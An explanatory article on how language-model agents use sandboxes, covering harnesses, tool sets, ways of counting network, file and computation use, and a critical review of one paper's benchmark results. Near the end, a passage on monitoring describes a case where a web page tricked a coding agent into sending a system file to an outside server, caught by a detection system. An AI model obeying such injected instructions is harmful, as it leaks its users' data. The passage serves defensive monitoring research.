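# How language-model agents use sandboxes: network access, files and computation

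## What can an agent do inside a sandbox?

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that repeatedly requests an action on a computer, reads the result and chooses its next action. The computer is usually a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a mistaken command can do little damage outside it. In the sandbox, the agent can run programs, read and write files, install software and calculate, and it can reach the internet if the operator (whoever sets up the system) allows it. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work this way. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this setup on non-coding tasks in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, using seven models and six kinds of task, including mathematics, chemistry and questions about long documents.

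Most sandboxes are containers. A container uses operating-system features to isolate a set of processes and their view of the file system (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Planarian*). It starts from an image, a stored file system that already contains the required software. Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so they start quickly but provide weaker isolation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at the Chinese company DeepSeek on which a single unit serves about three million sandboxes a day. The platform uses containers for most software work and small virtual machines where security matters more.

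A model uses a sandbox only through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its requests and returns the results. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends running the harness on trusted machines and only the model's commands in the sandbox.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access) and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run `ls`" to list the files in a folder. If the response is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

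Each new prompt contains all of the previous one plus the latest call and its output, so the prompt keeps growing. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the history passes a threshold. The full record of an agent's work on one task is called its trajectory.

A turn is one cycle of model output and environment response. OpenAI's documentation for sandbox agents uses the word this way, counting each model step as one turn, however many commands the sandbox runs before the model has to answer again. Bolin uses it more broadly, for everything between a user's request and the final message, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Any "per turn" statistic therefore depends on which definition is used. Even in the narrower sense, one turn may include several operations, because a shell command can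 chain others together.

An agent needs only a simple loop to work in a sandbox. In *Muted Distillation* (2026), a study of how to train agents that use fewer tokens, the model writes one block of shell commands per turn and a harness runs it in a container. If the output exceeds 12,000 characters, the harness returns only the first 6,000 and the last 6,000, so an agent that prints a long file has to search for the middle. Commands time out after 30 seconds. If a reply doesn't contain exactly one block of commands, the harness returns an error message and the turn is used up. The episode ends when the model submits an answer, exceeds its context budget or reaches the turn limit, which is 120 for questions about a collection of Treasury Bulletins and 50 for spreadsheet tasks.

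An agent's changes to a sandbox usually persist from one turn to the next. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, keeps the container running for the whole episode and preserves files, environment variables and running processes. An agent can therefore write a script, run it several turns later and correct it after reading the error.

### A shell, an editor and a way to stop

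Cheng and colleagues gave their models three tools. The first, `bash`, runs commands in a shell, the text interface for starting programs on Linux. The session keeps its working directory between commands, and if a command takes longer than ten seconds, the agent can keep waiting or interrupt it. The second, `file_editor`, shows files, creates them, inserts lines and replaces passages of text. The third, `finish`, takes no parameters and ends the run. If the agent never calls it, the run ends at 100 turns. The model writes its answer to an agreed file, which the harness collects afterwards.

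Strictly speaking, the shell would do for all the work. A shell starts other programs, so whoever has the shell has every program in the sandbox. `pip install` starts Python's package installer, which downloads a library and sets it up. `curl` sends a request to a web address. `python3 script.py` runs whatever the agent has just written, and older utilities such as `cat`, `grep` and `sed` read, search and edit text. Cheng and colleagues call bash a "meta-tool" because a model can use it to install or write the tools it lacks. (None of this gets around the operator's rules. `curl` fails in a sandbox with no network.)

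A coding agent can solve many problems with only a shell. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a report by the developers of mini-SWE-agent that it solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, with bash as its only tool. Other harnesses add dedicated tools for searching, reading and editing files. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that serves AI models, compared the two approaches using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both models had a lower average success rate in their makers' own harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, than in mini-SWE-agent, though they finished sooner. In the harness of *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a model typically has only two of the fifteen tools, a shell and an editor.

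A model still has to be fluent in the shell to use it as its only tool. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the loop fixed and replaced a set of eight tools with bash alone. The score of the smallest Nemotron-3 model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, fell from 25.2% to 10.2% on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after it had called tools that the harness no longer offered. The largest model, with 550 billion parameters, did slightly better with bash alone and made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench Verified and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues think it packed more work into each command. Their bash-only setting also removed some automatic checks on edits, so the number of tools may not explain the whole difference. The number of calls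 in a trajectory depends partly on the harness, so a comparison of two agents in different harnesses also compares the harnesses.

### External resources, files and computation

Cheng and colleagues divide agents' use of a sandbox into three kinds. External resource use means fetching something from outside, by installing a package or sending a network request. File operations are reading, searching, creating, editing or deleting stored files. Computation means running code to obtain a numerical or combinatorial result, so a script that only renames a hundred photographs does not count.

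Suppose a user places a file called `sales.csv` in the sandbox and asks for the average of the price column. In its first turn, the agent prints the first few lines of the file to learn the column names. It also decides to use pandas, a Python library for tables, and finds that it isn't installed. The agent installs pandas in the second turn. In the third, it runs a short script that averages the column and saves the result as `answer.txt`. It checks that file in the fourth turn and calls `finish`.

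Leaving the finish call aside, the agent has taken four turns. One of them fetched something from outside, three touched files and one computed. A usage rate is the number of turns with at least one operation of a given kind, divided by all turns, so the rates here are 25% for external resources, 75% for files and 25% for computation. They add up to more than 100% because the third turn counts twice. (Researchers also need rules for deciding which commands belong to which kind, and those rules can be contentious.)

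Instead of pandas, another agent might use `awk`, a small text-processing program that comes with most Linux systems. One line of `awk` reads the file and prints the average in a single turn. The agent gets the same answer but uses the sandbox quite differently.

### What the operator fixes in advance

Some of that profile is set before the model sees the task. Huang and colleagues' sample request for their platform specifies an image, limits the container to four processor cores and 4,096 megabytes of memory, and sets an idle timeout. Its network rules allow access to PyPI, the public store of Python packages, but block NPM, its JavaScript counterpart, so an agent in that container can install pandas but not a JavaScript charting library from NPM.

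Two of Anthropic's products give agents very different sandboxes. The sandbox in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection, so agents can use only what is already there, including pandas and several dozen other libraries. The container in Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* has up to 8 GB of memory and includes databases, a browser, and several programming languages with their package managers. The operator can leave its network open.

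Memory limits also affect which approaches succeed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model, one harness and six levels of resources. Each task in this benchmark, as Epoch AI describes it, is a folder with an instruction, a container environment and a test script. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than with strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits. One task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing pandas, scikit-learn and other data-science libraries, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models avoid this problem by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. The maintainers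 of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which gives agents eight hours for every task.

The harness can also supply tools that run outside the sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from external servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent in a container with no network may therefore still get information from the web through a search tool on the provider's machines, and this access would not appear in its shell commands.

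In their published system prompt, Cheng and colleagues tell the model to "feel free to install packages", require it to write code to a file and execute it, forbid answers typed in by hand and recommend a computational approach. Their sandbox also had internet access. The resulting rates therefore describe models that were both permitted and encouraged to use these tools, and part of the file use and computation is compliance with the prompt. A model with the same tools and a neutral prompt might well use them less.

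### One general image or an image for each task

Of all these settings, the choice of image most directly affects how often an agent installs software. Cheng and colleagues used one image of about 1.1 GB for all six non-coding domains. It contains Python and basic scientific libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, so the agent has to fetch anything more specialised during the task.

Coding benchmarks usually provide a separate image for each task, because a task concerns one project at one moment in its history, and the project's tests may run only with particular versions of its dependencies. These images take up a lot of storage. Cheng and colleagues put the images for SWE-bench Verified at 257 GB and those for SWE-Gym, a larger training collection, at 6 TB.

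The dependencies are still installed, but before the agent under study takes its first turn, so its trajectory doesn't include the installation. *daVinci-Env* (2026) starts from ready-made images for Python 2.7 and for versions 3.5 to 3.14, then copies in the project at the right point in its history. A separate agent writes the instructions for building the rest of the environment, and revises them if the tests fail. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) doesn't use container images, but it also installs each project's dependencies in a preparation stage and stores the result for reuse.

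In the sales example, if the image already contains pandas, the agent skips its second turn and finishes in three. External resource use drops from 25% of turns to zero. The agent treats the file exactly as before, but file operations rise from 75% to 100% and computation from 25% to 33% because there are fewer turns. A low installation rate in a coding study is thus weak evidence that agents seldom need outside software, since the software may already have been installed or the network may have been closed.

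Nobody knows at the outset everything an agent will need. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code, and in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. One agent classified the sentiment of product reviews, then plotted them and then modelled their topics, importing more libraries at each stage. Importing a package loads it into a program, and the package has to be installed first only if it is missing from the image. Some operators therefore use one very large shared image with hundreds of common packages, as notebook services such as Google's Colab do. The same agent, importing the same libraries, might install several in a 1.1 GB image and none in Colab's.

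## How are an agent's actions classified and counted?

Cheng and colleagues classify an agent's turns by searching the text of its commands. Their program extracts the code from each action, whether a shell command or a Python script, and looks for strings that the researchers associate with external resources, files or computation. `pip install` marks a turn as external resource use, for example, and `cat` marks it as a file operation. The usage rate for each kind is then the number of turns with at least one match divided by all turns, so five matches of the same kind in one turn count once. (The main text of the paper words the formula as "capability invocations / total turns", which would count all five and could give a rate above 100%. The appendix is more precise and is probably what the program computes.)

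### The matching rules

| Kind | What the program looks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| External resources | Package installation | `pip install`, `apt-get install` |
| | Web requests and scraping | `curl`, `wget`, `requests.get`, BeautifulSoup, selenium |
| | Specialist libraries | rdkit, biopython, pubchempy |
| Files | Shell commands | `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `head`, `tail` |
| | Python reading, writing and paths | `open()`, `json.load`, `pd.read_csv`, `np.save`, `os.path`, `glob` |
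| Computation | Solvers and integration | `scipy.optimize`, `fsolve`, `solve_ivp`, `quad` |
| | Loops | `range(N)` with N above 100, any `while` loop |
| | Combinatorics | `itertools.permutations`, `itertools.combinations` |

These are only examples of each pattern, so the program may look for more strings than the paper prints.

Specialist libraries fit awkwardly into the external-resources category. A script that imports RDKit, a chemistry library, counts as external resource use even if the library is already on the disk and the agent downloads nothing. This is partly reasonable, because RDKit isn't part of the basic software that Cheng and colleagues describe for their image, so an agent that uses it has probably had to download it. But the installation already counts as external resource use, and every later script that mentions the library counts again.

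The program also ignores results, so a failed installation counts the same as a successful one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to work out molecular properties from the names of compounds. It installed RDKit in turn 1, but the library wouldn't load because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy. The agent then installed Java in turn 8, looked up the program OPSIN with `curl` in turn 12, installed it in turn 14, and used it in turn 18 to convert the names into molecular structures. Turns 1, 8, 12 and 14 all match an external pattern, although turn 1 achieved nothing. Turn 12 also matches a file pattern because the agent filtered the web response through `grep`, even though it opened no file. Turn 18, which converted the names, matches no pattern on the printed list.

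A loop over `range(n)` counts as computation only if `n` is greater than 100. When `n` is a variable, a text search can't determine its value without tracing it. A `while` loop counts however short it is, even if it only waits for a download. Plenty of ordinary arithmetic matches none of the examples. The agent that averaged a column of prices with pandas, for instance, would have a computation rate of zero under the printed rules, even though it did compute something.

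### A ten-turn log

Suppose an agent has a file of chemical compounds and must estimate a property of each. The log below is invented, including the time each action takes in the sandbox.

| Turn | Action | Matches | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files with `ls` | none | 0.1 |
| 2 | Reads the CSV file with `cat` | file | 0.1 |
| 3 | Runs `pip install`, which fails | external | 5 |
| 4 | Runs `pip install` again, successfully | external | 24 |
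| 5 | Writes a script that reads the CSV, imports rdkit and loops 1,000 times | external, file, computation | 0.1 |
| 6 | Runs the script | none | 40 |
| 7 | Changes one line of the script | none | 0.1 |
| 8 | Runs the script again | none | 50 |
| 9 | Writes the answer with `open()` | file | 0.6 |
| 10 | Calls `finish` | none | 0 |

Three of the ten turns match an external pattern, three match a file pattern and one matches a computation pattern, so the rates are 30%, 30% and 10%. They add up to only 70%, because five turns match nothing, although turn 5 counts three times. (If `finish` isn't a turn, the rates become 33%, 33% and 11%. The turn counter in the paper's algorithm stops before it.)

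Turns 6 and 8 are awkward to classify because the command `python3 script.py` contains none of the strings that mark computation. The method therefore counts writing the loop as computation but not running it. Only one of the three external turns fetched anything useful.

The rates also depend on how the agent runs its code. Suppose it pastes the whole program into the shell for each run instead of saving it as a script. Turns 5 and 6 become a single turn, as do turns 7 and 8, and both new turns contain all the telltale strings. The log now has eight turns, with external use at 50%, files at 50% and computation at 25%, even though the agent has done the same work. The system prompt in Cheng and colleagues' experiment tells models to put their code in a file, which probably limits this effect there, but the effect is still a good reason not to compare their rates with those from another harness.

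### Tool calls, seconds and tasks

In Cheng and colleagues' loop the model makes one tool call per turn, so counting by tool calls instead of turns gives the same 30%, 30% and 10%. Other harnesses let a model send several calls at once. If the agent had sent turns 1 and 2 together, and turns 7 and 8 together, the log would contain ten calls in eight turns. The rates per turn would rise to 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%, while the rates per call would stay the same. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of the load that agents put on computers, notes that agent frameworks also differ in what they treat as a single call, and uses each framework's own definition.

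The breakdown by elapsed time is very different. The ten actions take 120 seconds in the sandbox. Turns that match an external pattern account for 24% of that time, turns that match a file pattern for less than 1%, and the one turn that matches a computation pattern for about 0.1%. The two runs of the script, which match no pattern, account for 75%.

Real logs are just as lopsided. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, calls shorter than a second make up 70% of Claude's tool calls but less than 1% of its tool time. Calls longer than a minute are 4.9% of the calls but take 92% of the time. The choice between counting calls and counting seconds therefore determines whether quick or slow commands dominate the total.

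An action's share of the time also depends on whether the time the model takes to generate its turns is counted. If the model in the invented log takes 18 seconds to produce each turn, the whole task takes 300 seconds, and the two runs' share of the time falls from 75% to 30%. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share of total running time at 71–98% across its benchmarks. In Cheng and colleagues' own timings of four models, execution in the sandbox took less than 4% of the total. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports much higher averages for tool execution, 19.8% with one model and 34.9% with another, excluding the time needed to start the container and the agent. Individual tasks in that study ranged from 0% to 86%.

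The share of solving time spent in the sandbox depends heavily on how much a model reasons, so it doesn't measure how much the model computes. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) gave models a sandbox with the mathematics program SageMath. The sandbox took 10–26% of the solving time for most models, but 55% for Grok 4.3, which did little reasoning around short pieces of code, and 4% for a Qwen model, which reasoned at great length.

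Another option is to count tasks. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each of 77 tasks. In 31 of them (40%), at least one run contacted a machine other than the model provider's. One connection in any of the three runs is enough to count a task, so the rate per turn could easily be very low. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly counted whole sessions, and found new imports in 30.8% of them. An operator deciding whether to open the network would want this kind of figure, because a task that needs even one download fails without it.

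The rate of external turns also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one task takes two turns, one of them external, and another takes 98 turns, none of them external. Pooling all the turns gives a rate of 1%, while calculating a rate for each task and then averaging gives 25%. The formula in Cheng and colleagues' appendix fits either procedure.

One can also count files rather than file operations. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the distinct files that a coding agent opens and measures the share of its steps that come before the first edit. An agent that reads the same file ten times has made ten file operations but opened only one distinct file.

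### A parser for coding agents

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, had a harder classification problem because their agents worked in different harnesses with different tools. They wrote a parser that translates each harness's records into a common set of actions. They ran it on 143,209 trajectories from 125 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and settings such as reasoning effort. The trajectories cover 860 Python tasks and 111 tasks in five programming languages.

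The parser takes one tool call at a time, together with its output, and assigns it a main operation from a list of ten:

- exploring the repository (the project's folder of code)
- searching it
- reading a file
- changing a file
- running a formal test
- inspecting the changes made so far
- installing or building packages
- another operation
- no operation on the repository
- unknown

It also records whether the file is a test file, whether a change creates, edits or deletes something, and whether a read is new or continues an earlier one. Like Cheng and colleagues' program, it uses fixed rules, so the same log always gets the same labels.

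Since each call has only one main operation, the shares do add up to 100%. In the invented log, the parser would probably label turn 1 as exploration, turn 2 as reading, turns 3 and 4 as package work, turns 5, 7 and 9 as file changes, and the two runs as other operations. The parser leaves out the closing call. Of the nine remaining calls, 33% change files and 22% involve packages. The script in turn 5, which counted three times under the pattern rules, now counts once, as a file change.

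Badertdinov and Golubev use different sets of calls to compute totals and shares. An agent's total number of actions includes every attempted call, even those the harness rejected because the model formatted them badly. The shares cover only calls that ran and that the parser could identify as doing something to the repository. Rejected calls therefore don't lower an agent's share of reading or testing, but multiplying the reading share by the total number of actions doesn't give the number of reads.

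The parser's ten categories fit the three kinds of sandbox use poorly and are useful mainly for file operations. None covers network requests or computation, so a `curl` command and a numerical simulation could both be classified as "another operation". Package installation shares a category with building software, which may not require a download.

### How accurate are the labels?

Badertdinov and Golubev audited their parser on 500 actions. They drew the sample after finalising the rules and excluded the 1,475 trajectories they had used to debug the rules. Six language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the actions without seeing the parser's answers. An action received a reference label only if at least five of the six models agreed. For the main operation, they did so on 94% of the actions.

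The parser matched the reference label for the main operation 82.4% of the time. It did better on whether a read was fresh or continued (96.6%) and worse on whether a file was a test file (77.0%) and on the type of file change (68.8%). The figure for all four labels together was 77.5%. This can be higher than the figure for file changes only if the two have different denominators, so the 68.8% presumably covers only actions that change a file.

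The parser's label for the main operation therefore differs from the panel's in about one case in six. The sample deliberately included many rare operations and ambiguous shell commands, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate across the whole corpus, and the parser may do better on common cases. The panel consisted of six models and no people. Because the models were trained on similar text, they may make the same mistake and produce a wrong reference label. The audit also can't show which actions the parser missed entirely. Even so, it provides more than Cheng and colleagues, who give no error rate for their patterns.

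In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) categorised the actions of three coding agents by hand. Manual categorisation would hardly be practical for 143,209 trajectories.

A language model can also label the actions directly. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B read each shell command with its output and describe its purpose, such as installing dependencies or running tests. The model could add a category when no existing one fit, and it produced 334, which the researchers merged into ten. Unlike a search for fixed strings, this approach could recognise `python3 script.py` as a calculation if the output made that clear. However, another model, or the same model in another run, might define the categories differently.

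Comparing tools by name can mislead, because the same command can count as an edit in one study and a read in another. To compare harnesses, Gloaguen and colleagues treat the `sed` command in Codex as equivalent to the editing tool in Claude Code. But `sed -n` usually just prints lines from a file, and Badertdinov and Golubev count it as a read. In their data, it is the most common way recent GPT models read files.

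### Logs from the operating system

All of these methods start from the trajectory, which contains the agent's commands and their printed output but doesn't show what a program does while it runs. Bühler and colleagues recorded that separately by running Codex in a small virtual machine and logging the system calls made by the agent and every process it started. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine.

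In one task, the agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. It ran a few lines of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The trajectory records this as one action, but the system log shows 35 connections. Later the agent ran a ready-made script for searching Google Scholar. The script stopped because a library was missing, and the system log shows that it contacted no server. Classifying actions by name would still count this as a web search.

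A monitor like this would correct several of the errors in the invented log. It would record connections in turn 4, and perhaps in turn 3, depending on why the installation failed. It would record none in turn 5, where the agent only typed the name of a library. It would also show the script opening the CSV file in turns 6 and 8. External use would fall from 30% of turns to 20% or 10%, and the number of turns involving files would rise from three to at least six.

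Computation is harder to see this way because a program doesn't need the operating system's help to multiply two numbers. A long simulation may leave little more than a record that Python started. Bühler and colleagues also drop frequent calls that name no file, program or host, including those for managing memory and most operations on files that are already open. Processor time is a possible substitute. *AgentLens* measures it and finds that a tool call often keeps one processor core busy for most of its duration. But compiling software also keeps a processor busy, so high processor time doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is computing an answer.

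A monitor inside the sandbox also misses web searches that run on the model provider's machines. For these searches, it records only a connection to the provider, which Bühler and colleagues exclude from their count of contacted hosts. The log doesn't record why an agent acted. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that at this level, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. The number of events is also a problem, because a single shell command can set off a long series of them.

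Zheng and colleagues try to join the two kinds of record with a system that intercepts the messages between the agent and its model and links each message to the system events that follow. The system traces which process started which, looks for events within a fraction of a second of the model's reply, and matches file names and addresses that appear in both the messages and the events. In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a system file to an outside server. The system reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model recognised the attack from those. Monitoring slowed the agent by about 3% on average. However, the interpretation again depends on a language model, and the evidence for it is three case studies without an error rate.

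## How does sandbox use differ between mathematics, science, documents and writing tasks?

Cheng and colleagues applied their matching rules to agents working on six kinds of non-programming task. They gave seven models the same sandbox and also had each model answer the same questions in one response without tools, so the experiment shows both how agents used the sandbox and whether their answers improved with it. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-4B. All date from 2025, making them older than most of the coding models described so far.

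### The benchmarks and the comparison

| Domain | Benchmark | Questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2025, a US school competition | 30, each attempted 16 times | Program compares answers |
| Physics | UGPhysics, undergraduate problems | 650, from 13 subjects | Language model judges |
| Chemistry | ChemBench, multiple choice | 450, from nine kinds of task | Exact match |
| Biomedicine | MedXpertQA, expert-level multiple choice | 500, text only | Exact match |
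| Long documents | AA-LCR, reasoning across several documents | 100, each attempted 4 times | Language model judges |
| Instruction following | IFBench, requests with strict constraints | 300 | Program checks constraints |

The instruction-following tasks are the closest to writing in this set, but the writing is unusual. One task requires three sentences about medieval history that all have the same number of characters and share no words. A program checks these constraints, so the score doesn't measure how well the sentences read.

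A direct answer could be up to 65,536 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), or 64,000 for Claude. In the sandbox, an agent had a limit of 100 turns, and the same number of tokens had to cover its whole trajectory, including the output of commands, which left somewhat less room for its own reasoning. Only the document tasks had a larger allowance, 131,072 tokens.

The two conditions differ in other ways too. In the document tasks, the model answering directly had about 100,000 tokens of documents in its prompt, while the agent had them as text files in a folder. The agent also had a system prompt written for the sandbox. Any gap in accuracy therefore reflects the combined effect of all these differences.

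Because these benchmarks are public and the sandbox had internet access, an agent might look up the answers. The researchers reworded the problems to prevent this and read a sample of the trajectories by hand. A sample would probably reveal widespread cheating but could miss a few cases.

### What agents did in each domain

The first version of *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported these rates for each domain. The last three columns give the percentage of turns that match each kind of use.

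| Domain | Turns per task | External resources | Files | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.7 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 43.4% |
| Physics | 7.9 | 9.4% | 16.1% | 5.4% |
| Chemistry | 14.1 | 18.4% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Biomedicine | 6.5 | 4.3% | 27.3% | 12.7% |
| Long documents | 27.2 | 0.2% | 26.2% | 4.5% |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 2.3% | 29.9% | 11.8% |

These figures are averages over the "strong" models, which are all except Qwen3-4B. The researchers define a strong model as one that did better with the sandbox than without it, so the figures describe models that mostly benefited. Averaging would also hide any large difference in behavior between models in the same domain, such as between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.

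Weighting each domain's rates by its number of turns gives the paper's overall averages of 6.2% for external resources, 21.1% for files and 12.5% for computation. The researchers therefore seem to have pooled turns across domains, which gives the long document tasks the most influence. If they also pooled turns within each domain, multiplying a domain's rate for one type of use by its average number of turns per task gives the average number of turns per task that involve that use.

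By that estimate, a mathematics task has about four turns with computation, compared with fewer than two in every other domain. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and an agent can solve or check many of the problems by trying every case in a loop. Cheng and colleagues also report that the models checked their solutions numerically. The matching rules suit this benchmark particularly well because they count any loop of more than 100 steps as computation.

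The printed patterns probably undercount computation in physics. Its computation rate is 5.4%, less than half that of biomedicine, yet undergraduate physics is unlikely to need less calculation than medical questions. Solving a physics problem often means putting numbers into a formula or rearranging equations with an algebra library, and the patterns match neither. The gap between mathematics and physics is therefore likely to be smaller than the table suggests.

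Chemistry has the highest rate of external use, at about 2.6 turns per question. In a demonstration on Cheng and colleagues' project page, the agent receives the systematic name of a compound and has to choose the matching SMILES string, which is a way of writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. The agent downloads a package for PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and uses it to convert the name. (Since scripts that only mention a chemistry library also count, agents made fewer downloads than the 18.4% implies.)

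In long-document tasks, agents went outside the sandbox in only 0.2% of turns, or about once every 18 tasks. The answers are in the folder, and agents spent around seven turns per task on recognisable file operations, more than twice as many as in any other domain.

Instruction following nevertheless has the highest *rate* of file use, although its tasks involve no documents. Its trajectories are much shorter, so three file turns make up a larger share. Some of these turns probably involve the agent's own drafts and checking scripts. In the medieval history task, the agent wrote a small program to count characters and find shared words. A program can easily count characters, which is hard for a model that reads text as tokens. The sentences in the agent's first attempt were 90, 95 and 91 characters long, and two of them shared the word "the". By turn 12 the agent was combining sentence templates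 automatically, which gave 363 sets of sentences that met both constraints.

Most turns match none of the patterns. The three rates for physics add up to 30.9%, so at least 69% of turns matched nothing. The same holds for long documents, and in mathematics at least 40% of turns matched nothing. Many of these turns presumably repair a saved script or run one, which the patterns don't detect.

### A prompt that demands code

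The abstract of the first version says that models "spontaneously access external resources to acquire new knowledge". "Spontaneously" is hard to accept, because the system prompt encourages installing packages and requires running code. It also tells the model that it is an expert in solving complex problems with code, and not to "just think about the answer".

Another part of the prompt recommends external data and simulations, and includes the line "The more comprehensive and computational your approach, the better". The last part forbids even using comments and print statements to think in words. The researchers made small adjustments for each domain, mainly to the format of the final answer.

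The prompt probably raises the rates overall, but it does not explain the differences between domains well, because it was nearly the same in all six. It encouraged agents to install packages and use external data in every domain, yet they used external resources about 90 times as often per turn in chemistry as with long documents. Most of that difference must come from the task. The pattern across domains is therefore better evidence about agents than the level of any single rate.

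Biomedicine may be an exception. Medical exam questions depend largely on knowledge and judgement, and often require no calculation. If the model has to derive "B" by running a program, it may choose the answer first and then write a program that outputs it, for example by giving each option a score and printing the highest. This could explain why 12.7% of biomedical turns match a computation pattern, but confirming it would require reading the trajectories.

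### Does frequent use go with better answers?

The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the sandbox, then with it, from the current version of Cheng and colleagues' paper.

| Model | Mathematics | Instruction following | Physics | Chemistry | Long documents | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 59.3 → 72.0 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 60.5 → 61.8 | 37.0 → 38.0 |
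| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 55.8 → 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 60.3 → 74.7 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 73.0 → 61.3 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 52.3 → 58.5 | 26.2 → 28.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 65.0 → 68.7 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 60.3 → 61.8 | 40.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 34.7 → 40.3 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 24.6 → 23.9 | 14.4 → 18.2 |
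| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 8.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 9.4 |

Accuracy rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. Without Qwen3-4B, which is also excluded from the usage rates, the average change was +8.2 points in mathematics, +5.3 in instruction following, +5.1 in physics, +4.3 in chemistry, +2.0 with long documents and −0.4 in biomedicine.

Agents computed most in mathematics and also improved most there, which fits the idea that more sandbox use brings more gain, although they used files least in that domain. The other domains don't fit the idea well. Biomedicine had the second-highest computation rate but no average gain. In physics, all seven models improved, even though computation rates were low and rates of other sandbox use were moderate. Agents used external resources most in chemistry, but four of the six stronger models gained 3.2 points or less there,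 and MiniMax-M2's 14.4-point gain accounts for much of the average.

Six domain averages are too few to reveal anything but a very strong relationship between sandbox use and improvement, and they don't show one. There is also little reason to expect one. A single search through all the cases can solve a competition problem, while five turns spent on a package that won't load raise the external rate without contributing to the answer. Models also had different amounts of room to improve. GPT-5 gained 10.1 points in mathematics, where it could have gained at most 12.2.

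Several of the changes are small enough to be chance. With 500 biomedical questions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about three points, so Claude's gain of 1.0 could easily be chance. GPT-5's loss of 6.8 points is about twice the standard error. MiniMax-M2's loss of 11.7 points on 300 instruction-following tasks is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. These losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that strong models "consistently benefit".

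Cheng and colleagues say that weaker models may fail to benefit from the sandbox, but GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 were each the best of the seven without it in the domain where their scores fell with it. Kimi K2, which lost 5.0 points in biomedicine, was second best there without the sandbox. Perhaps the sandbox, or the prompt that came with it, replaced a way of answering that already worked. But GPT-5 was nearly as good as MiniMax-M2 at following instructions without the sandbox, and it gained 7.0 points with it.

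The sandbox seems to have had less to offer in biomedicine than in physics, because calculation alone doesn't supply a diagnosis. Agents could have searched the medical literature online, but only 4.3% of their turns involved any external resource. Cheng and colleagues instead suggest that the models failed to make full use of the sandbox, citing the short biomedicine trajectories of 6.5 turns. But physics trajectories were barely longer, at 7.9 turns, and the sandbox helped there.

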